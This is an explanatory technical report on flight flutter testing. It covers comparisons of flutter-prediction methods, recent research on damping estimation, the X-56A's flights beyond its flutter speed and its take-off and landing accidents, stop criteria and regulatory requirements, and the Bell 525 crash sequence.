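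Lind used the recordings to compare five methods: damping extrapolation, the flutter margin, the flutterometer, the envelope method and the turbulence method. The envelope method draws a curve over the peaks of a dying vibration and finds t̄, the time at the centroid of the area under the curve. This time is near the start of the recording if the vibration dies quickly and halfway through if it does not die at all. Engineers therefore extrapolate 1/t̄ to the speed at which it equals 2 divided by the length of the recording. The turbulence method needs no artificial shaking. It fits an equation that calculates each measurement from the ones before it, and derives a stability margin similar to Zimmerman and Weissenburger's.

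In his first comparison, Lind made a prediction for each Mach number using only the test points at that Mach number. The speeds below are in feet per second, and a dash means the method gave a negative or imaginary speed.

| Mach number | Damping | Flutter margin | Envelope | Turbulence | Flutterometer | Reference speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 664 | – | 732 | 591 | 652 | 660 |
| 0.60 | 657 | – | 696 | 715 | 697 | 705 |
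| 0.65 | – | – | – | 2,867 | 741 | 749 |
| 0.70 | 780 | – | – | 751 | 782 | 791 |
| 0.75 | – | 843 | 837 | 806 | 821 | 832 |
| 0.80 | 882 | 870 | 884 | 886 | 852 | 871 |

At Mach 0.80 all five predictions were between 852 and 886 feet per second, and the true speed was 871. At lower Mach numbers the methods that rely on flight data alone often failed. At Mach 0.65 the turbulence method gave nearly four times the reference speed, and the other three gave no usable speed. The main cause was poor data. The shaking didn't always excite the bending mode, and only 15 of the 21 test points gave a usable damping value. Fitting a quadratic requires three good readings, but there were at most two at the low Mach numbers.

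The flutter margin predicted the flutter speed to within 1 foot per second at Mach 0.80, but it gave no usable prediction at four of the six Mach numbers. Its main advantage depends on the frequencies moving together early, and on this wing they stayed apart until very close to flutter.

Only the flutterometer's predictions were below the reference speed at every Mach number, by 8 to 19 feet a second. However, the wing fluttered only near Mach 0.80, and Lind calculated the reference speeds at the other Mach numbers from a model and assumptions about how the wing would behave. The flutterometer also starts from a theoretical model of the wing, so its close agreement at those Mach numbers may partly reflect shared assumptions. Near Mach 0.80, it was the least accurate of the five methods, but its error was on the safe side. The damping, envelope and turbulence methods predicted flutter 11 to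 15 feet a second too high, so a crew relying on them would have expected the wing to be stable at a speed where it had already broken.

In Lind's second comparison, which is closer to what a crew would see during a test, each method predicts the flutter speed at 10,000 feet after every test point, using all the data collected so far. Until about 350 knots, the damping readings showed no trend towards instability, and the four methods that use only flight data gave scattered predictions or none. Above 350 knots, all four converged on the correct speed of 460 knots, and damping extrapolation and the flutter margin did particularly well. The flutterometer's prediction dropped slightly after the first test point and then stayed constant, below the true speed. The comparison mixes data from different Mach numbers, which the theory behind the methods doesn't allow, and Lind considers it valid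 only for a limited, mostly subsonic range like this one.

Kehoe's point that warning comes late applies to this wing. The damping readings showed no useful trend until about 76 percent of the flutter speed, so a crew relying on them would have had no sign before then of where the limit lay.

### The model early and the data late

Lind recommends using the flutterometer at the start of a test, when the flight data are least informative, and increasing speed until the aircraft approaches its predicted limit. Near that limit, the crew should rely more on the methods that extend measured trends, which are accurate by then. Lind adds that the crew must still proceed with extreme caution.

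This order makes sense because a low estimate matters more as the test goes on. At 250 knots it hardly matters whether the crew believes that flutter lies at 440 knots or 460, since they will not fly at either speed for some time. Near the end, the same error can determine whether the aircraft is cleared for the last part of its envelope. The flutterometer could not reduce the error, because this version of it widened the range of possible models but never corrected the central model.

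The change from one method to the other is also the most dangerous moment in the scheme, because the crew has to fly past a cautiously calculated limit while relying on trends that may be slightly too optimistic. On the test wing, the optimistic predictions at Mach 0.80 were off by less than 2 percent, but 2 percent of 460 knots is about 9 knots, and some flutter develops within a few knots. A team could reduce the danger by taking shorter steps after the change and staying well below the extrapolated speed.

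The evidence for this advice comes from a single small wing with one ordinary kind of flutter. Lind notes that the wing's calculated flutter speed was very sensitive to small changes in the distribution of mass, and that the need to protect the F-15 made it less like a real aircraft wing. A larger aircraft with more modes might give the data-based methods more trouble, and a poorer model might leave the flutterometer's predicted speed too high. The general argument for starting with a model is stronger than this one test, because the damping showed no trend at low speed that could be extended, and more sophisticated curve fitting could not have found one.

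### What recent work improves

Much of the newer research tries to extract more information from the same measurements. *Global Description of Flutter Dynamics via Koopman Theory* (Song and Huang, 2025) simulates a thin panel in supersonic flow that approaches flutter abruptly. Flutter begins when a dimensionless parameter proportional to dynamic pressure reaches 517.4. A straight line fitted to the flutter margins predicted 518.6 with perfect data and 537.7 with noisy data. A quadratic fitted to the noisy data was less accurate, predicting 541.2.

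Their own method gave 517.4 in both cases. It replaces the panel's nonlinear motion with a linear model in many more variables, built from 80 successive measurements, and includes the flutter parameter. Engineers can then calculate stability at an untested value of the parameter without choosing a curve for the damping. But the training data ran from 450 up to 510, which is within 1.5 percent of the limit, and included 15 simulated runs at each of 61 settings. No flight crew could collect that much data so close to flutter. The method handles noise better than the older ones, but this experiment doesn't show that it can predict the limit from further away.

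Near the limit, engineers may have trouble telling whether a vibration is growing or dying out. *Physics-constrained identification of near-flutter aeroelastic damping from finite records* (Méndez, 2026) describes a simulated wing section just above its flutter speed. Its vibration grew by only about 1.3 percent over 60 cycles, which noise could easily hide. Frequency is much easier to measure, because a small difference in timing adds up with every cycle.

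Méndez uses the frequency to help determine the damping. Simulations at six speeds showed that, near flutter, the two change together along a nearly straight line,

ω = ω_f + 3.75σ,

where ω is the frequency, ω_f its value at flutter, and σ the growth rate, which is negative when the vibration is dying. The algorithm accepts only combinations on this line. In theory, this makes the estimate of σ more precise by a factor of √(1 + 3.75²), or about 3.9, and trials with simulated noise confirmed it. In one case the algorithm needed 5 cycles instead of 15 to get the sign right more than 95 percent of the time. In a noisier case, closer to flutter, it needed 15 instead of 60. For a wing that vibrates three times a second, 60 cycles take 20 seconds and 15 take 5, so the crew could spend much less time at the most dangerous points.

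However, Méndez found that if the line's slope is wrong enough, the estimated damping can change sign, so that a growing vibration appears to be dying out. Engineers would have to establish the slope from an independent model or earlier tests, and Méndez suggests a looser constraint where they are unsure of it.

Faster analysis could also shorten the wait before the next decision. *A Data-driven Approach for Rapid Detection of Aeroelastic Modes* (Das, Marzocca and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm tested on recordings from flutter tests of a Gulfstream aircraft. The algorithm identified the modes at each test point in less than 45 seconds on an ordinary laptop, even though the data were noisy and 5 of the 92 accelerometers had failed. It describes the aircraft only at the current speed, so other methods are needed to predict its behavior at the next one.

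All these methods estimate a single flutter speed, but near the speed of sound there may be several. Saxena and Shrivastava (2026) mapped the flutter limit of a simulated wing section in *How the elastic axis folds the transonic flutter boundary*, using a speed index that accounts for the section's size, mass and stiffness. Flutter began at an index of 1.30 at Mach 0.70 but at only 0.47 at Mach 0.868. Close to Mach 0.90 the boundary folded back on itself, so at a single Mach number the section could become unstable and then stable again as the index rose. A crew that extrapolated a trend from Mach 0.70 would have no warning of the dip, and a curve with a single zero cannot describe the fold.

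Saxena and Shrivastava drew the map from 80 simulations, most of which they placed where a statistical model, a Gaussian process, was least certain of the boundary. The map correctly classified 63 of 64 independent simulations. They also calibrated its uncertainty so that conditions that are too uncertain can be left unclassified. In their tests, at most 1.8 percent of the remaining classifications were wrong. This rate is an average over the whole map, and they warn that it does not hold at each condition or along the boundary, where a test crew would most need it to. The simulations also ignored the air's viscosity, and in other studies including it removes the fold but leaves the dip.

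Their work also shows how a simulation can be badly wrong without producing an error message. Like Méndez, they found that overly long time steps could make an unstable section look stable. With one setting of their software, the calculated angle of the wing section reached 7.28 degrees while its surface in the simulated airflow turned by no more than 0.22 degrees. The air forces therefore barely responded to the motion, every run looked stable, and the dip vanished from the map. Comparing the two angles over a few time steps was enough to find the fault.

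## Measuring the aircraft and checking the model at each test point

A flight test can mislead a team without warning, as the faulty simulation did by making every run look stable. If the crew disturbs the structure too weakly, an aircraft close to flutter looks the same as one far from it, so engineers have to check that each measurement worked before they rely on the result.

### From steady flight to a damping figure

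The pilot first brings the aircraft to the planned speed and altitude and holds it there. If the speed drifts during the recording, the data come from a mixture of conditions. By the 1980s, as Kehoe describes, a computer on the ground could calculate how far the aircraft was from the planned condition and send the difference to a cockpit display so the pilot could correct it. The pilot can reach some test speeds only in a dive, which leaves little time for the test. On the C-5A transport, a run through the shaking frequencies normally took 60 seconds, but crews used a 30-second version in dives.

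The crew then disturbs the structure. The simplest way is a pulse, in which the pilot moves a control sharply and lets go. This takes only a moment and needs no extra equipment. With a shaker, the crew can sweep through a range of frequencies to find the resonances, tune the shaker to one, and switch it off abruptly so that the vibration dies away by itself.

Accelerometers around the aircraft record the response, which usually contains several modes at once. Engineers can separate some of them by adding and subtracting the signals from the two wingtips. Adding the signals preserves motion in which both tips rise together and cancels motion in which one rises while the other falls. Subtracting them does the reverse. Every mode has nodes, points that stay still while the rest of the structure moves, and an accelerometer at a node does not detect that mode. In the talk *Aeroelastic certification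 with EASA*, Garcia (2026), a structures expert at the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, advises placing accelerometers away from the nodes of the critical modes.

For a single mode that is dying away, engineers can calculate the damping from the height of two peaks:

ζ ≈ ln(x₀/xₙ) / (2πn),

where x₀ is the first peak and xₙ is the peak n cycles later. If the vibration falls from 10 units to 4.7 in three cycles, the damping ratio is 0.04, or 4 percent. In the 1930s and 1940s engineers usually did this by hand between flights, and some rode in the aircraft to do it sooner. Computers now fit several modes at once, while the aircraft is still in the air.

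The team compares this figure with the prediction and with the earlier test points. Garcia checks that the damping margin is adequate and that there is no large, rapid fall in damping. Damping of 4 percent is reassuring if the model predicted 4 percent and the last point gave 4.2. If the model predicted 7 percent and the last point gave 7, the same reading is a reason to stop, even if it is above the team's minimum. Garcia says the usual step is only 5 to 10 kilometres an hour near a light aircraft's never-exceed speed, with a new disturbance and damping measurement each time.

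### When the disturbance is too weak

Suppose a mode has a true damping of 4 percent, and noise can move any reading of a peak up or down by half a unit. If the disturbance starts the vibration at 10 units, comparing the first peak with the one three cycles later gives a damping of between 3.2 and 4.9 percent. If the vibration starts at only 2.5 units, the same noise widens the range to between 0.9 and 7.9 percent. A measured damping of 0.9 percent would stop most test programmes, while 7.9 percent would make the aircraft appear to have plenty of margin.

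In the 1950s, the team that tested the B-58, an American supersonic bomber, found that it had to shake the structure at least three to four times as hard as natural turbulence did. Kehoe takes this finding from Mahaffey's *Flight flutter testing the B-58 airplane* (1975), first presented at a symposium in 1958. The B-58 carried hydraulic shakers that weighed 25 pounds each and produced a force of 40 pounds at 7.5 hertz, rising to 150 pounds at 40 hertz.

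A later test on an F-16XL fighter compared the two kinds of disturbance. At Mach 0.9 and 30,000 feet, a small vane on the wing excited all the structural modes. Turbulence, which the crew reported as light to moderate, excited only the 8-hertz mode well. It also gave consistently lower damping estimates than the vane did. Low estimates are a cautious error because they would make a team stop too early. Missing a mode is more dangerous, because the engineers could have seen healthy damping at 8 hertz and told the pilot to go faster when another mode was about to flutter.

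In a 1950s test of a vertical tail's stability, a crew flew past the flutter speed without noticing. Pulses of the rudder had not made the tail flutter. The crew then used thrusters, small rockets that fire once for about a fiftieth of a second, and the tail fluttered at a speed 5 knots lower than the one they had already tested. Kehoe's source, *Flight flutter testing using pulse techniques* (Stringham and Lenk, 1958), reports that after an aircraft fluttered at a lower speed than it had previously flown, engineers began routinely using control pulses and explosive charges as they increased speed. Flying at a given speed without flutter therefore doesn't prove that the aircraft is stable at that speed, or even at lower speeds.

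In the simplest theory this should be impossible, because even the smallest disturbance grows above the flutter speed. Kehoe doesn't explain this case, but there are two likely reasons a pulse might reveal nothing. A pilot usually can't move a control sharply enough to excite modes above about 10 hertz, so the pulse may hardly have excited the critical mode. Friction in the hinges and linkages can also absorb a small vibration but not a larger one, which then grows. Garcia warns that friction in the control surfaces can hide a mode even on the ground, where engineers have plenty of time to look for it.

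Modern control systems weaken the pilot's pulses further. The F-16XL had a filter between the stick and the control surfaces that began to block motions faster than 1.6 hertz. A simple filter of this kind passes only about a fifth of the amplitude of a motion at 8 hertz. A pilot could strike the stick hard and think the test was vigorous even though very little of the motion reached the structure.

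The Transavia PL12, a light aircraft, passed its first flutter tests in 1986. The crew had used control pulses and whatever turbulence they met to shake the aircraft. On a later flight in rough weather, the rudder and tail boom began to oscillate violently because the turbulence shook the tail harder than anything in the tests had.

As von Schlippe's equation implies, a small response can mean either a stable aircraft or a small shaking force. To tell them apart, a team has to know how hard it shook the structure and check that every mode the model predicts appears in the recording. A mode that doesn't appear has not passed the test, and the crew needs to repeat the point with a stronger or differently placed disturbance. German engineers found in the 1930s that a badly placed shaker could produce such a poor response that flutter came as a surprise.

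Crews may be reluctant to shake an aircraft hard when they think it is near its limit. Garcia argues that exciting the modes sufficiently is safer, because the team can then follow the damping as it changes. The case of the 1950s tail supports this, even though the thrusters set off the flutter. The aircraft would have met a strong disturbance eventually, and it was better for that to happen during a test, when the crew was watching for trouble, than in a storm with passengers on board.

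Strong shaking creates its own problems. The force from a spinning off-centre weight rises with the square of its speed, so a weight that shakes the structure gently at 5 hertz produces a hundred times the force at 50. The force from a vane rises with the square of airspeed, so it is four times as strong at 400 knots as at 200. The equipment also adds mass, which changes the modes that the engineers want to measure. The shaker on one wingtip of the YB-52 bomber weighed 150 pounds, and the team had to put a similar weight on the other tip. For the XB-36, engineers designed equipment weighing 400 to 500 pounds for each wing, but never installed it.

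Teams keep trying to use turbulence because it adds no mass and costs nothing. According to Garcia, the crew needs several minutes at a test point to get a precise damping measurement from turbulence. Newer algorithms can be accurate in much less time, but only if their assumptions about the turbulence and the structure are right, and it is still unclear how to quantify the uncertainty in their results. Garcia thinks these limits may rule the method out for large aeroplanes.

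### Correcting the model

An accurate measurement that disagrees with the prediction shows that the model is wrong, but it rarely shows which part. Suppose the model predicts a wing bending frequency of 5.0 hertz and the crew measures 4.8. The frequency of a simple vibration is proportional to √(k/m), where k is the stiffness and m is the moving mass. The wing could therefore be 7.8 percent less stiff than the designers thought, or have 8.5 percent more moving mass. Either correction makes the model match the measurement, but the two corrected models may predict different flutter speeds.

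Engineers need other evidence to choose between possible corrections to the model. They can weigh the parts or go back to the ground vibration test. They can also use the next flight as a check. If they write down the corrected model's prediction for the next test point beforehand and the measurement agrees, the correction was probably sound. A model that engineers have adjusted to fit all the old points hasn't yet passed this test.

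A large part of the evidence for certification comes from the model rather than from flight measurements. European rules for light aircraft require designers to show that the aircraft is free from flutter up to 1.2 times its design dive speed, the highest speed used in the design. The flight tests go only as far as the dive speed itself. Crews do not fly the remaining 20 percent, nor do they fly every combination of fuel, payload, worn hinges and failed parts. Garcia calls the flight test the "last safety net" and says that it is not normally reliable as the only way of showing compliance. The test's main value is often to show how far engineers can trust the calculations for conditions that nobody will fly.

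### An aircraft meant to pass its flutter speed

One aircraft, the uncrewed X-56A, did fly in the region that engineers normally study only through calculations. Designers usually make wings stiff enough to keep flutter well outside the flight envelope, but this adds weight. The US Air Force and NASA used the X-56A to find out whether a control system could hold a lighter, more flexible wing steady instead. The aircraft had a 28-foot wingspan and a maximum weight of about 525 pounds. Lockheed Martin built two of them, each with a set of stiff wings and a set of very flexible ones.

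The X-56A is a tailless flying wing whose flutter involves the motion of the whole aircraft. Schaefer, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Flying Beyond Flutter with the X-56A Aircraft*, trace the flutter to the pitching of the aircraft and the bending of its wings, two motions whose frequencies move closer together as speed rises. When the centre of the aircraft pitches up, both wings bend upwards, which lets energy pass between the two motions.

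The team's model had 325 variables. Only 12 described the aircraft as a rigid body, 50 described 25 structural modes, and most of the rest represented the delayed air forces, the control-surface actuators, and the sensors. The model predicted which two motions would combine, and the flights confirmed the prediction.

The steps shrank from 10 knots to 5 once the aircraft was within 10 knots of the predicted flutter speed. At each new speed, the team worked through the same series of tests:

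| Test | What the team did | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Rap | Moved the outermost wing flaps by 1 to 1.5 degrees for a quarter of a second | Damping ratio above 0.04 |
| Flying qualities | The pilot steered to set climb angles of up to 10 degrees and bank angles of up to 45 degrees | Aircraft stable and flyable |
| Frequency response | A computer fed a mixture of sine waves into the control system | Gain margin above 3 decibels and phase margin above 30 degrees |
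| Model identification | A computer moved all five pairs of flaps at once, each with its own pattern | None; the data went into the model |

Engineers read the damping moments after the rap. This is the combined damping of the aircraft and its controller, so it can look adequate even if the aircraft would break up without the controller. It also doesn't show how close the controller is to failing. Similarly, someone watching a broom balanced almost motionless on a hand can't tell how much slower the hand could be before the broom fell.

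The gain and phase margins measure how far off the controller's reaction could be before the aircraft became unstable. Gain is how strongly the controller reacts to a given motion. With a margin of 3 decibels, it could be wrong by a factor of about 1.4. The phase margin concerns delay. Thirty degrees is a twelfth of a cycle, so the controller could react about 28 milliseconds late to a vibration of three cycles a second. These requirements were modest. For aircraft seeking European certification, Garcia gives margins of 6 decibels and 60 degrees, which allow a factor of 2 in gain and a delay of a sixth of a cycle.

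The team calculated these margins after landing and used the trend to estimate the margins at the next speed. If the current or estimated margins were too small, the engineers retuned the controller before going faster. An aircraft that met every requirement at its current speed could therefore still need retuning before it flew faster. Schaefer and colleagues give no formula for extending the trend, so the decision also depended on the engineers' judgement.

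Miller (2022), in *X-56 Flight Test and Lessons Learned*, reports many places where the detailed models failed to match the flight data. The team had to retune the controller several times and stopped using some control surfaces, because the measured effects were too far from the predicted ones. Measurements improved the models a great deal, but the engineers still didn't fully understand some of the differences. Schaefer and colleagues, by contrast, describe general agreement between the models and the flights. Both accounts can be true, because a model may correctly predict which motions will combine and at about what speed, but still be too inaccurate for designing a controller that has to stop them.

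### Beyond the flutter speed

As the flights went on, the team used Zimmerman and Weissenburger's flutter margin to predict the speed at which flutter would begin. Predictions made from low speeds were far off, but by the time the aircraft was 10 knots from flutter, the prediction was within 1 knot. The team also used this prediction to decide when to change to smaller steps, and it became accurate just in time. If it had still been 10 knots too high, the team would have taken another full step when it should have taken a smaller one.

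Flutter began at 114 knots with a lot of fuel on board and at 111 knots with little. The tank was in the tail, so the centre of gravity moved forward as the engines burned the fuel. At the start of a flight, 112 knots was below the flutter speed, but by the end it was above it, so a test point that the crew cleared at 112 knots with a full tank would not have remained clear.

The team had to stop suppressing the flutter to observe it. The computer applied a rap and then froze every control surface, leaving the aircraft to vibrate freely. The controls stayed frozen for only one cycle of the vibration at first, but the team gradually lengthened this to three or four so that engineers could see whether the motion was growing. The controller then switched back on and damped it out. The team began these tests below the flutter speed. At the flutter speed, the vibration neither grew nor died away.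 About 2 knots faster, it was approaching the test limits by the third cycle, and the team did not freeze the controls at higher speeds.

The aircraft made 31 flights with the flexible wings between 2017 and 2019, expanding its speed range from 60 knots. With the controller working, it flew at up to 120 knots, 6 to 9 knots above the flutter speed, depending on the fuel load. Miller says it flew up to 10 percent above the flutter speed.

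Near the flutter speed and above it, the aircraft also rocked slightly in pitch the whole time. The actuators did not respond to very small commands, so tiny motions were effectively uncontrolled and the flutter began to grow. Once the motion was large enough for the actuators to respond, the controller stopped it from growing further. The X-56A's instability therefore showed only in small motions, whereas a small disturbance had failed to reveal an instability on the 1950s tail. A team that looked at only one size of vibration could have misunderstood either aircraft.

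### The accidents happened near the ground

None of the X-56A's early accidents involved flying too fast. On Lockheed Martin's first flight with the stiff wings, the nose bounced repeatedly after touchdown and settled only as the aircraft slowed. The company added a fluid damper to the nose wheel's leg, which raised the damping ratio of the bounce to about 0.15. The nose still bounced a couple of times on landing, which the team considered acceptable.

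NASA then flew the second aircraft eight times with stiff wings. On the eighth landing the bouncing grew instead of dying away, and damaged the aircraft. High-resolution video showed that the leg had not compressed at all. Engineers examined the same part on the other aircraft and found that the tube had bent permanently and was catching on the fuselage fitting around it. The original design had allowed only for vertical forces. A stationary tyre has to start spinning very quickly when it touches the runway, which pushes the leg backwards. With that force included, the load was close to what would bend the tube.

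The damping ratio of 0.15 was nearly four times the minimum that the team later required in flight. But it applied only to a leg that could slide freely, so it was no longer valid once the tube had bent. The team thickened the tube, replaced the fitting with a bearing that could tilt, and rebalanced the spring and the damper.

The worst accident happened on the first take-off with the flexible wings. As soon as Lockheed Martin's aircraft raised its nose, it pitched up, stalled, fell back onto the ground and was destroyed. Miller explains that the lift on this unstable design acted well ahead of the main wheels, so it pushed the nose further up as the weight moved from the wheels to the wings. The stiff-winged aircraft had the same fault, and its take-offs were bad but survivable. The flexible wings made the problem worse because their tips bent upwards and lost lift. The wings were swept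 back, so the tips were behind the rest of the wing, and losing lift there pushed the nose up even more. The team estimated that this extra push was probably enough to cause the stall.

The detailed models could not have shown this, because engineers had built them for designing the controller and they described the aircraft only well clear of the ground, with no landing gear. The simulators in which pilots practised did not usually include bending wings. The team was already working on a simulation that combined the two, but as research, and nobody required it before the first flight. The team therefore had no useful prediction for this take-off to check against the aircraft's behaviour. The build-up approach also gave little protection, because Lockheed Martin went straight from stiff wings to very flexible ones, and the first test of the new wings near the ground was a full take-off.

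Before flying its own flexible wings, NASA dropped the aircraft a short distance onto its wheels. The nose bounce died away much more slowly than with stiff wings, because much of the energy went into the flexible wings, which had very little damping. The engineers estimated that a normal landing would probably have been unstable. They moved the main wheels forward and changed the landing gear so that the aircraft sat with its nose higher and needed to rotate less at take-off. They also finished the combined simulation, which showed that landings would be marginal at best, and designed a controller to damp the wings during touchdown. The first successful flight with flexible wings was on 31 August 2017, and Miller says the take-off and landing matched the simulation very well.

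Miller concludes that take-off and landing were riskier than the flutter tests, partly because the designers had shaped the landing gear around an emergency descent by parachute. Miller also thinks they concentrated too much on flutter and too little on making the aircraft robust. Checking a model against measurements protects an aircraft only in the conditions where someone makes the comparison. The X-56A team made it thoroughly near 111 knots because everyone expected danger there. Many flights went nowhere near the flutter speed, but every flight included a take-off and a landing, and nobody had examined those few seconds as carefully until the accidents.

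The bouncing on the first landing and the poor take-offs with stiff wings were warnings, although that is easier to see in hindsight. The team treated them as faults to reduce to an acceptable level. At 110 knots, a similar departure from expected behaviour would have stopped the expansion until someone could explain it.

With only one aircraft left after the loss of the first, Miller writes, the team became too cautious in the flutter tests and nearly ran out of support before it reached the flutter speed. Miller thinks three aircraft would have been about right for a project of this size, because the team could then have risked losing one or two. Miller also thinks the surviving aircraft could probably have flown deeper into flutter and perhaps come close to a second kind, in which the wings bend and twist. The engineers expected from the flight data that this second kind would begin at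 138 to 144 knots.

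## Stop criteria and who may invoke them

The X-56A team flew faster only while damping and control margins stayed above set values. Setting stop criteria like these in advance spares the crew a decision they may otherwise have to make within seconds, in an aircraft that is already shaking. The criteria have to cover more than limits on readings, because an aircraft can be in trouble while every reading is in range.

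### Four reasons to stop

A team may stop because a measured value reaches a limit, a trend is getting steeper, a measurement disagrees with its prediction, or an instrument the team needs has failed.

The most familiar stop criteria are limits, such as the X-56A's minimum damping ratio of 0.04. A limit must be set short of real danger because the aircraft keeps moving while someone reads the value and reacts. The V-22 pilot who spoke to the Flight Test Safety Committee described working out limits from ground tests, models and earlier flights, then tightening them by a margin based on the hazard analysis.

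A value can also be acceptable but worsening too quickly. Suppose a team has set a minimum damping of 3 percent and measures 6.0, 5.7 and 5.0 percent at three speeds 10 knots apart. All three readings pass, but the second drop is more than twice the first. If the drops keep growing at that rate, the next reading will be about 3.4 percent and the one after that below zero. A trend criterion might stop the expansion whenever damping falls by more than half a percentage point in one step, whatever its value.

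After a change to the V-22's load-limiting software, the test team repeated its load tests and compared each result with those from earlier flights. If the results began to diverge, the crew stopped before reaching any limit, because the loads could soon start to rise much faster. A load well below its prediction is also a reason to stop, since the prediction for the next test point comes from the same faulty model.

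Losing an instrument may call for a stop even when the aircraft is behaving normally. If the radio link fails while a pilot is accelerating towards a new flutter test point, nobody on the ground can see the damping, and the pilot should slow to a speed already cleared. The team needs to decide beforehand which sensors are essential, because an aircraft with dozens of accelerometers can lose several harmlessly unless one of them is the only one that picks up the critical mode.

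The V-22 pilot would drop planned test points whose data nobody needs, and would also have the crew abandon a point in flight once it can no longer produce useful data.

Teams write all this down before flight partly because some failures leave no time for discussion, and partly because people judge a borderline reading differently once they have something to lose by it. When the reading appears, the aircraft may be in position in good weather with only one point left on the card. Someone can usually think of a harmless explanation, as Gulfstream's engineers did for earlier wing drops before a fatal G650 take-off test in 2011. The day before the flight, nobody knows which reading will be inconvenient. Writing the criteria down also exposes disagreements, since two engineers may agree that a condition should be "brief" but have different lengths of time in mind.

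### Who approves a test and who can end it

The criteria come from a hazard analysis, which lists what could go wrong in a test, what might cause it and how the team will prevent it. The V-22 pilot insists that this analysis be specific to the test technique, the aircraft's current configuration and the flight conditions. For a rolling pull-up at 55 knots and high altitude, the hazards included overloading the structure, the subject of the test. They also included disorientation in the turns before the pull-up, loss of pitch control if the aircraft became too slow, and a growing oscillation. An engineer who knew only about structural loads would probably have missed some of these, so the V-22 team had handling specialists in the control room even for load tests.

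People outside the test team then review the plan and commonly grade its risk as low, medium or high. The grade determines who must approve the test. A manager close to the programme may approve a routine flight, while a dangerous one goes to someone more senior, who has less reason to want the data soon. The review can easily become a formality. The pilot said that even on the V-22, too often one person wrote the test plan, another drafted the hazard analysis, and the reviewers sent back no comments.

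Grading risk only by how severe and how likely an accident would be assumes that somebody can estimate both. In 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, used that definition of risk in its order on flight-test risk. The current version also accounts for uncertainty, according to the V-22 pilot. This matters most in envelope expansion, where a team may honestly rate an accident as unlikely when it knows only that nobody has yet flown under the test conditions.

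During the flight, specialists in the control room each watch their own part of the data, and a test director talks to the crew. Anyone on the team, in the air or on the ground, may end a test, usually by calling "knock it off". The crew then returns to a safe condition before anyone asks for reasons. Teams deliberately require more agreement to restart a test than to stop it, because they can lose the aircraft if they wrongly continue, but usually only a test point or a flight if they wrongly stop.

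Organisations differ in how much of this they make compulsory. In 2016 a prototype of Bell's 525 helicopter crashed, killing both pilots. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, Bell had written risk worksheets for the type of test involved. It also encouraged pilots to fill in a personal risk assessment before flying, but did not require it, and the two pilots had none on file for that day. The 525 test programme got a safety officer with dedicated duties only after the accident.

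### What the law requires of large aeroplanes

For large aeroplanes, the US regulation 14 CFR 25.629 includes two of these stop criteria in general terms. It requires designers to keep the aircraft free from flutter throughout an envelope that extends 15 percent beyond the design dive speed, with the margin added both at constant altitude and at constant Mach number.

For an aircraft with a dive limit of Mach 0.85 at 25,000 feet, a 15 percent increase in equivalent airspeed at constant altitude brings it to about Mach 0.98. At constant Mach number, the same increase requires descending into denser air. Dynamic pressure rises with the square of equivalent airspeed, so the air pressure has to be 1.15², or 1.32, times as high, which means flying at about 18,400 feet. Designers have to consider both cases because flutter depends on Mach number as well as dynamic pressure.

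According to FAA guidance, some of the required combinations correspond to altitudes below sea level. For an aircraft already at its dive speed at sea level, increasing equivalent airspeed by 15 percent at the same Mach number would require air as dense as the standard atmosphere about 8,000 feet below sea level. No crew can fly there, so designers must cover this part of the margin with calculations and wind tunnel tests.

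The flight tests go up to VDF/MDF, the highest airspeed and Mach number that the crew demonstrates in flight. They have to show a "proper margin of damping" at all speeds up to that point and "no large and rapid reduction in damping" as the aircraft approaches it. Because the second requirement concerns a trend rather than a limit, an aircraft could have plenty of damping at the highest test speed and still fail if the damping was falling steeply as it approached that speed.

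The rule permits a lower top speed when a crew simulates a failure in flight, provided engineers use other tests or analysis to show that the aircraft stays free from flutter over the rest of the required range.

The flight-test wording is the same in *14 CFR Ch. I (1–1–24 Edition)* (2024) and the February 2026 text published by CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations. Between the two versions, the list of failures that designers must consider gained an entry for combinations such as the loss of two hydraulic systems.

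The rule gives no numbers for "proper" or "large and rapid". The FAA's *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024), the current advisory circular on the rule, describes an acceptable way to comply, but not the only one. A manufacturer still has to turn these terms into figures that an engineer in a control room can apply while a pilot waits for an answer.

### The Bell 525's last test

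On 6 July 2016, the crew of a twin-engine Bell 525 helicopter was testing how it responded to losing one engine at increasing speeds, with a heavy load and the centre of gravity well forward. Both engines kept running, but training software reduced their combined power to what one could supply. The rotor slowed, and after a deliberate delay of about a second the pilot lowered the collective, the lever that sets the pitch of all the main rotor blades together. This reduced drag on the blades so the rotor could speed up again. A test was complete when the rotor reached 103 percent of its normal speed.

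The crew flew the first three tests in level flight at 102, 131 and 145 knots. To go faster, they had to descend gently, and they completed tests at 155, 160, 165 and 175 knots. The last test was at 185 knots, the helicopter's never-exceed speed at the time. The final two speed increases were 10 knots each, twice as large as the two before them.

If rotor speed fell below 86 percent, the crew was to stop the test, recover the rotor, leave the training mode and return to level flight. The cockpit display warned of low rotor speed below 90 percent. Engineers on the ground watched live data on loads, vibration, rotor speed and the flapping of one blade, and a second helicopter flew alongside. Earlier in the same flight, the crew had aborted a test because of two torque spikes that seemed to be caused by gusts.

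The NTSB reconstructed the last test from the recorded data:

| Time into test | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.5 seconds | The crew stops lowering the collective, with the rotor at about 92 percent |
| 6 to 7 seconds | The helicopter begins to vibrate at about 6 hertz |
| 10 seconds | Vibration at the pilot's seat passes 1 g |
| About 12 seconds | An engineer on the ground calls "knock it off", and the test director radios the crew |
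| 12.5 seconds | A general warning tone sounds in the cockpit |
| 13.5 seconds | Rotor speed, which has fallen to 86 percent, starts to rise |
| 16 to 18 seconds | The collective goes up again and rotor speed falls below 80 percent |
| 21 seconds | The rotor blades cut off the tail |

The vibration began in the main rotor, whose blades can swing slightly forwards and backwards as they turn. In the scissors mode, neighbouring blades move together and apart, which shakes the fuselage at 6.8 hertz at full rotor speed. At 92 percent of full speed, the frequency drops to 6.2 hertz, and there the vibration began to reinforce itself in two ways. First, it shook the pilot's arm, which moved the collective about 0.2 inches for every g and changed the pitch of the blades in time with the shaking. Second, the system that corrects for gusts responded to the vibration as if it were a disturbance and moved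 the rotor controls, which strengthened the scissors mode.

Between 5 and 11 seconds, the vibration at the pilot's seat grew from less than 0.1 g to more than 1 g. At 6 hertz, that is an average increase of at least 6.6 percent per cycle over 36 cycles, which corresponds to a damping ratio of about −0.01. This slightly negative damping made the instruments unreadable within a few seconds.

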